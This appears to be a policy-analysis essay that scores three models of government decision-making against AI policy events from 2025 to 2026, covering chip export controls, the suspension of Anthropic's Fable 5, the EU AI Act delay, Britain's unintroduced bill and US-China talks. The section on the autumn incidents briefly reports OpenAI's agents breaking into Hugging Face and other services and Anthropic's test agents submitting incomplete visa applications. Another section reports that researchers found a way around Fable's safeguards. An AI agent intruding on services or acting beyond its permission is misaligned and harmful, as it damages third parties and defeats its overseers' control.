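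The participants stated many of their positions in public. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the controls were handing the Chinese market to Huawei. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made a similar case. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the H20 a negotiating chip in trade talks. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, and several former security officials took the opposite side. That autumn, the Wall Street Journal reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other advisers had persuaded Trump not to offer Xi Jinping a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips.

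A unitary-actor model with Sullivan's aim would have predicted no loosening. The model does better if we assume the government wanted to trade chips for Chinese concessions. It then had a reason to relent in July 2025, because China had restricted exports of rare-earth minerals in April and the two countries had since negotiated a truce. But a forecaster would have had to know about this new aim in April, when officials were still defending the H20 licence requirement on security grounds.

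The governmental-politics model explains the July decision by Huang's access to the president, whom he had met a few days earlier. But access had been a poor predictor in the spring. On 9 April NPR reported that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the H20 after Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club, yet the government told Nvidia the same day that the chip would need a licence.

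The organisational-process model accounted well for how Commerce carried out the April decision, which was by sending Nvidia a letter, as it had in August 2022. The model gave no reason to expect a reversal three months later, because neither the agency's staff nor its powers had changed.

### A change of personnel in November 2026

The latest tightening comes close to the test proposed earlier for telling the models apart, in which an influential opponent of a policy leaves while everything else stays the same. Huang resigned in November 2026 over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. On 16 November the administration announced that it would require a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using them in data centres there. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* adds that companies with American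 headquarters are exempt.

A model of bargaining officials and firms predicts tighter rules once the most effective advocate of sales leaves. Huang's resignation does not isolate this effect, because the scandal itself may have made officials more afraid of Chinese espionage, which would have led a unified government to tighten the rules too. (Beijing calls the spying accusations groundless.) Officials had also probably begun drafting the rule before Huang left, since a rule that names five countries takes time to write.

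Reporting on the dispute inside the administration is stronger evidence. The week before the announcement, Bessent said he was frustrated that Lutnick's department was taking so long to restrict certain Nvidia chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Treasury and the State Department helped draft the new curbs. Sixteen months earlier, Bessent had held the same office and spoken of the H20 as something to bargain with, so a forecaster could not have inferred his position from his job.

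Trump meanwhile put off tougher limits, telling reporters that he did not want to insult China just before his visit. In an interview with Fox News he suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. The final policy closed a loophole and left the question of tougher limits for later, roughly as the compromise model would predict. A single decision-maker who wanted both a lead in AI and a good summit might have chosen the same policy, but probably would not have let the rule take effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi. That timing looks more like the result of a department following its own schedule.

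### Beijing's limits on purchases

China has resisted buying some chips that the United States allowed it to buy, though American arguments about chips often assumed it would buy whatever was allowed. In July 2025, weeks after Washington agreed to allow sales of the H20, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip, and officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. In January 2026, Chinese customs officers stopped H200 shipments, but Beijing approved some purchases later that month.

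A unitary-actor forecast would have been right if it assumed that China aimed to end its dependence on American chips, which Chinese leaders had publicly called for over several years, but wrong if it assumed that China aimed to build the best AI systems soon. The governmental-politics model would explain the decision by the competing interests of technology companies that wanted Nvidia's chips and ministries that wanted customers for Chinese ones. It predicts partial approval, which is what happened, but a leader who wanted some American chips without becoming dependent on them would also have rationed purchases. As with China's 2023 rules on generative AI, the public evidence does not show which explanation is correct.

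### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards against use in hacking. Three days later the US government forced it offline. Press accounts describe what happened in fair detail.

The dispute began several weeks before the release. According to The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, officials approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get early access to Mythos. They later learned that about 50 more already had access, including a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of having ties to China. Officials at the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA wanted to impose export controls, but others in the administration thought that too drastic.

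On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that his researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The officials referred him to Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) describes the disclosure as almost an accident, because the call had been arranged to discuss something else. According to Politico's account, summarised in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, Amazon was responding to a request for feedback. If Politico is right, officials were already looking for problems with the model.

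The next day Bessent met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and others. Officials held three calls with Amodei and gave him 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Trump approved export controls although some in the White House worried about the effect on innovation, according to the Wall Street Journal report relayed in Nairametrics' *Amazon CEO's complaint triggered block on Anthropic AI models* (2026). Lutnick's department issued the order because it administers export controls, although other officials had largely kept him out of the debate on Mythos.

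Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and did not specify the security concern. The order barred all foreign nationals from access, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Trump therefore authorised the suspension and Commerce ordered it, after pressure mainly from the security agencies and a group around Bessent. Most of the detail comes from unnamed officials who had reason to blame Anthropic. Some of them said the company was unwilling to work with government experts, but its spokesperson said its technical staff had met officials online throughout the following weekend. Bailey (2026) points out in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* that a month later the government had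 still not officially explained why it imposed the restrictions or lifted them.

### What a forecaster could have predicted on 11 June

Nobody appears to have published a forecast of the suspension, so the predictions in this table were made afterward, using facts that were public the day before it happened.

| Model | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unitary actor | The government asks for a fix but protects a leading American product | Wrong about the severity |
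| Organisational process | If the government acts before its new testing scheme is ready, it uses a power it already has | Right |
| Governmental politics | Security agencies want controls, economic advisers resist, and the president chooses | Right about the division, vague about the outcome |

Official texts would have misled all three forecasters. Trump's order of 2 June, which set up voluntary testing, included a clause stating that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement" for new models (Miami Herald's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence*). Yet Anthropic needed a licence ten days later. The clause limited only its own section of the order and did not affect the separate law on export controls. It would have reassured a forecaster looking for the government's intentions, though one looking for its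 existing powers might have noticed that the clause didn't cover export controls.

The organisational-process model could also explain why the suspension, which was aimed at foreigners, cut off Americans too. Export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Officials wrote that rule for things like blueprints, and it produces strange results for a product with a very large number of anonymous users. But officials may have wanted a worldwide shutdown anyway, since Politico says the White House had spent much of the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable completely.

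The unitary-actor model also explains part of the government's response. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request soon after the government acted against Fable, so the concern extended beyond one company that officials disliked. But a government acting consistently on the danger would not have singled out Fable. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same minor flaws without any workaround, and Bailey notes that some of those models had been available since October 2025.

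The length of the suspension is one of the few matters with a dated forecast. On 20 June, prediction markets gave a 57% chance that Anthropic's models would be back by 1 July, according to Digital Applied's *Fable 5 & Mythos Hit US Export Controls* (2026). Lutnick lifted the licence requirement in a letter dated 30 June, 18 days after imposing it (Cyber Security News, 2026). If that letter counts as restoration, the forecast scores 0.18, somewhat better than always saying 50%. If the question required customers to have access by the deadline, a two-day delay in switching the models back on would have changed the score to 0.32.

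Officials had already told reporters that they wanted to end the restrictions once Anthropic had accounted for everyone with access to Mythos and strengthened Fable's protections. One official said Lutnick was by then presenting himself as the company's advocate. Both reports suggested the suspension would be short. A forecaster who treated the government as a unitary actor would have reached the same conclusion from the disadvantages of keeping a leading American model off the market.

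### A milder response to worse incidents

The government responded more gently in the autumn than it had in June, even though it now had more to worry about than a possible misuse of Fable. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and other services. While Anthropic was testing its own agents, they had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website.

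At the end of September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. On 29 September he and six technology executives signed the White House accord on AI safety. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). The name follows Trump's order to officials to call AI "super intelligence".

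The Force is a committee that coordinates existing agencies. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs, who run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering office and the government's personnel agency. Under its charter, the Force is to consider whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. It has 120 days to report, so its recommendations are due on 1 February 2027 if the period began on 4 October.

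Clayton sounded stricter than the president. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), he says developers are responsible when their products hack a website, and the government must turn the accord's commitments into action. At its first meeting, the Force set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. It also gave a study of AI risks to the president's science advisory council, which Sacks leads (Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*). By the end of November, the Force had imposed no new duty on any laboratory.

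A unitary-actor model in which the government responds to expected harm does not easily explain this sequence. The flaw in Fable led to a worldwide shutdown although it had caused no known attack, while real intrusions led to a voluntary accord and a committee. The model can still explain these responses if the government mainly fears foreigners obtaining American capabilities. It would then react more strongly to an AI model that a company linked to China might be using than to agents that escaped from an American laboratory by accident. This version predicts that the next compulsory measure will follow a leak or theft rather than an accident.

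Under the organisational-process model, the difference depends on which agency had a suitable power. Commerce could stop an export within a day. No agency had a procedure as quick for punishing a laboratory whose agents had misbehaved, so officials formed committees to design one. The model would also have predicted that an existing official would take charge, although it was less obvious that this would be an intelligence chief rather than someone from Commerce or CISA.

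The governmental-politics model predicts a compromise between those who wanted binding rules and those who wanted none, and a voluntary accord with a study of compulsory reporting fits that prediction. Under this model, Sacks is also worth watching, since his council is now assessing the risks. UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* cites a Politico report that several influential Republican senators did not know about the Force before Trump announced it. If senators whose support he would need to pass a law did not know about the plan, Trump was probably not bargaining with them, which counts against the model as an explanation of his decision to create the Force.

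These explanations all came after the event. The organisational-process model has a small advantage because it explains both June and October without assuming that the government's goals changed.

### The US-China dialogue

In an analysis that was online by early June 2026, the British think tank Chatham House judged that several barriers had made cooperation on AI "near impossible". It mainly blamed rivalry between the United States and China, which it said had brought discussions of global AI governance to a standstill. It thought a durable system might emerge only in response to a crisis.

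The two governments held talks within four months. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Trump and Xi agreed at the White House the next day to set up a safety channel (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to test advanced models before release and a direct line for warning each other about serious incidents. He added that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

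The next exchange was due by November, and the presidents did discuss AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails but did not go into what superintelligence means. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese state news agency's account was less specific, quoting Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

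A forecast that the leaders would talk about AI by the end of November was therefore correct. Their meeting is not enough to confirm a forecast that officials would have compared their methods of testing models by then, because a promise to exchange methods doesn't show that the exchange took place.

The talks also do not amount to restraint, because neither government agreed to slow its companies down, limit the size of training runs or admit inspectors. The American chip rule took effect on the day of the meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

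Chatham House's forecast looks very different depending on what it was about. If "near impossible" means a 5% chance, it scores as follows.

| Question, to be resolved by 30 November 2026 | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Will the two governments hold official talks on AI? | Yes | 0.90 |
| Will they accept binding limits that the other side can check? | No | 0.0025 |

The second reading is closer to the analysis, in which Chatham House argued mainly, and correctly, that enforceable agreements were politically untenable because China could not accept outside access to its models and the United States did not want to constrain its industry. Its remark about a standstill was out of date by September. The idea that a crisis might bring cooperation is harder to judge, because Chatham House did not define a crisis in advance. A defender could count the summer's incidents as one.

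Forecasters should not have ruled out talks because of the rivalry. A unitary actor gains from a direct line even to an enemy if the line prevents a war that neither side wants. The United States and the Soviet Union set up such a line in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A forecaster who used the base rate would have given further talks a good chance.

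For the same reason, the dialogue is weak evidence of whether either state is willing to pause. A government that intended to race would also have good reasons to talk, such as learning about its rival or calming markets. If such a government would join the dialogue 80% of the time and one prepared to pause would join 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2. China's joining would then raise the probability that it is prepared to pause from 20% to only 23%.

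Properly applied, the unitary-actor model predicted that the United States and China would hold talks without restraining AI development. Under the organisational-process model, governments usually take a new subject to an existing channel, and the two did put AI into their trade consultations. In the governmental-politics model, an administration split between people who want deals with Beijing and people who want more controls settles for a dialogue that requires no concessions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes an analyst who thought both sides preferred to begin with something easy, such as farm trade. That preference fits the unitary-actor model as well as the governmental-politics model.

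Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A published list of incidents that each side must report would be a sign that the dialogue had moved beyond general statements about human control.

### The European Union postpones its rules

The EU's AI Act originally required companies to meet strict duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from 2 August 2026. A new law that took effect six days before that date postponed most of these duties to December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, it moved the start date from August 2027 to August 2028.

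This outcome was harder to predict than an ordinary delay because the duties would have begun if no one had acted. The Commission had to propose a change, and the member states and the Parliament had to agree on it in time.

A forecaster in July 2025 had conflicting evidence. At the start of that month, the heads of more than 40 European companies publicly asked for a two-year pause, and a Commission spokesman replied the next day that there would be none. The bodies writing the technical standards that companies would use to prove compliance were already behind schedule. In August, many member states missed their deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act.

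The postponement was hard to predict from national or European interest, because the EU wanted both safe AI and faster growth and had passed the Act only a year earlier. Chatham House attributes the EU's retreat to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and worries about growth. If the last two changed what the whole EU wanted, a unitary-actor model can explain the postponement, but a forecaster would have had to guess how much weight the EU would give each aim.

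Industry's position predicted the delay better than the Commission's statements did, and the missed deadlines predicted it better still. The organisational-process model predicted that a law nobody was ready to apply would start late. It also gave a rough idea of the length of the delay, since the standards needed more than a few extra months. The governmental-politics model also did well, since the 16-month delay fell between the two years that companies wanted and the Commission's promise of no delay.

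### Britain's missing frontier AI bill

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It won a majority of more than 170 seats that July, and the new government repeated the aim in vaguer terms in its first legislative programme. More than two years later, the government had not introduced a bill.

Counting votes worked well for predicting American legislation but would have failed badly here. The governing party had promised the law and had the votes to pass it against any opposition, but ministers never introduced a bill for parliament to vote on. A forecaster using the governmental-politics model should have concentrated on the small group that controls the government's agenda, and on what else that group wanted.

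Chatham House says the British government pledged regulation but focused instead on attracting American investment and aligning its business environment more closely with the United States. In February 2025, soon after Trump returned to office, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. It also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A forecaster who treated Britain as a unitary actor, saw those decisions and assumed it wanted to stay close to Washington would have predicted that regulation would be delayed.

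A dispute about whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work took up much of the responsible department's time. A forecaster using the organisational-process model could have predicted a slow start from this, but could hardly have predicted a delay of more than two years.

Party positions therefore predicted the wrong result in Britain, while industry positions predicted the right one in both Britain and the EU. However, governments do not reliably do what large technology companies ask. Assuming that they do would correctly predict the results in the EU and Britain and the H20 and H200 sales, but not the H20 licence in April 2025, the suspension of Fable or the chip rule of November 2026, which all went against the company most affected.

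### Verdicts

| Decision | Best-supported model | Evidence available beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, 2022 to 2024 | Unitary actor | Sullivan's speech |
| Chip reversals, 2025 and 2026 | Governmental politics | Public positions, a misleading leak |
| Suspension of Fable 5 | Organisational process | Existing export-control powers |
| Response to the summer's incidents | No clear winner | Almost none |
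| US-China dialogue | Unitary actor | Chatham House's forecast, earlier talks |
| EU postponement | Organisational process | Late standards, industry's request |
| Britain's missing bill | Unitary actor, narrowly | Manifesto, alignment with Washington |

The unitary-actor model wins three of the six decisions that have a winner, but this is very weak evidence in its favour. Assigning the six wins at random would give at least one of the three models three or more wins 88% of the time. Small changes in scoring could also change several verdicts. Judging the Fable suspension by its timing instead of its legal form would favour the governmental-politics model, and judging the dialogue by its venue would favour the organisational-process model.

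Hindsight helped the unitary-actor model most, because its correct predictions on Britain and the dialogue depend on choosing an aim that fits what happened. A forecaster who had given Britain the aim of leading the world on AI safety, which its previous government had stated openly, would have predicted a bill. The governmental-politics model gained from leaks that appeared only after the decisions. Reporters learned which agencies wanted export controls on Mythos because the suspension had already made it news. The organisational-process model relied more on powers and deadlines that anyone could have looked up beforehand, but a forecaster would still have had to pick the relevant power out of hundreds.

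The choice of cases also biases the test. Reversals and sudden bans attract reporters, who uncover the disputes behind them, so a list of famous decisions favours models that explain decisions by internal disputes. It also leaves out the many months in which a government considered a measure and did nothing. A fairer sample would take a fixed date each quarter, list the AI measures then under discussion in each government, and record forecasts from all three models and from the assumption of no change. Most of the outcomes would be uneventful, and the assumption of no change would probably be hard to beat.
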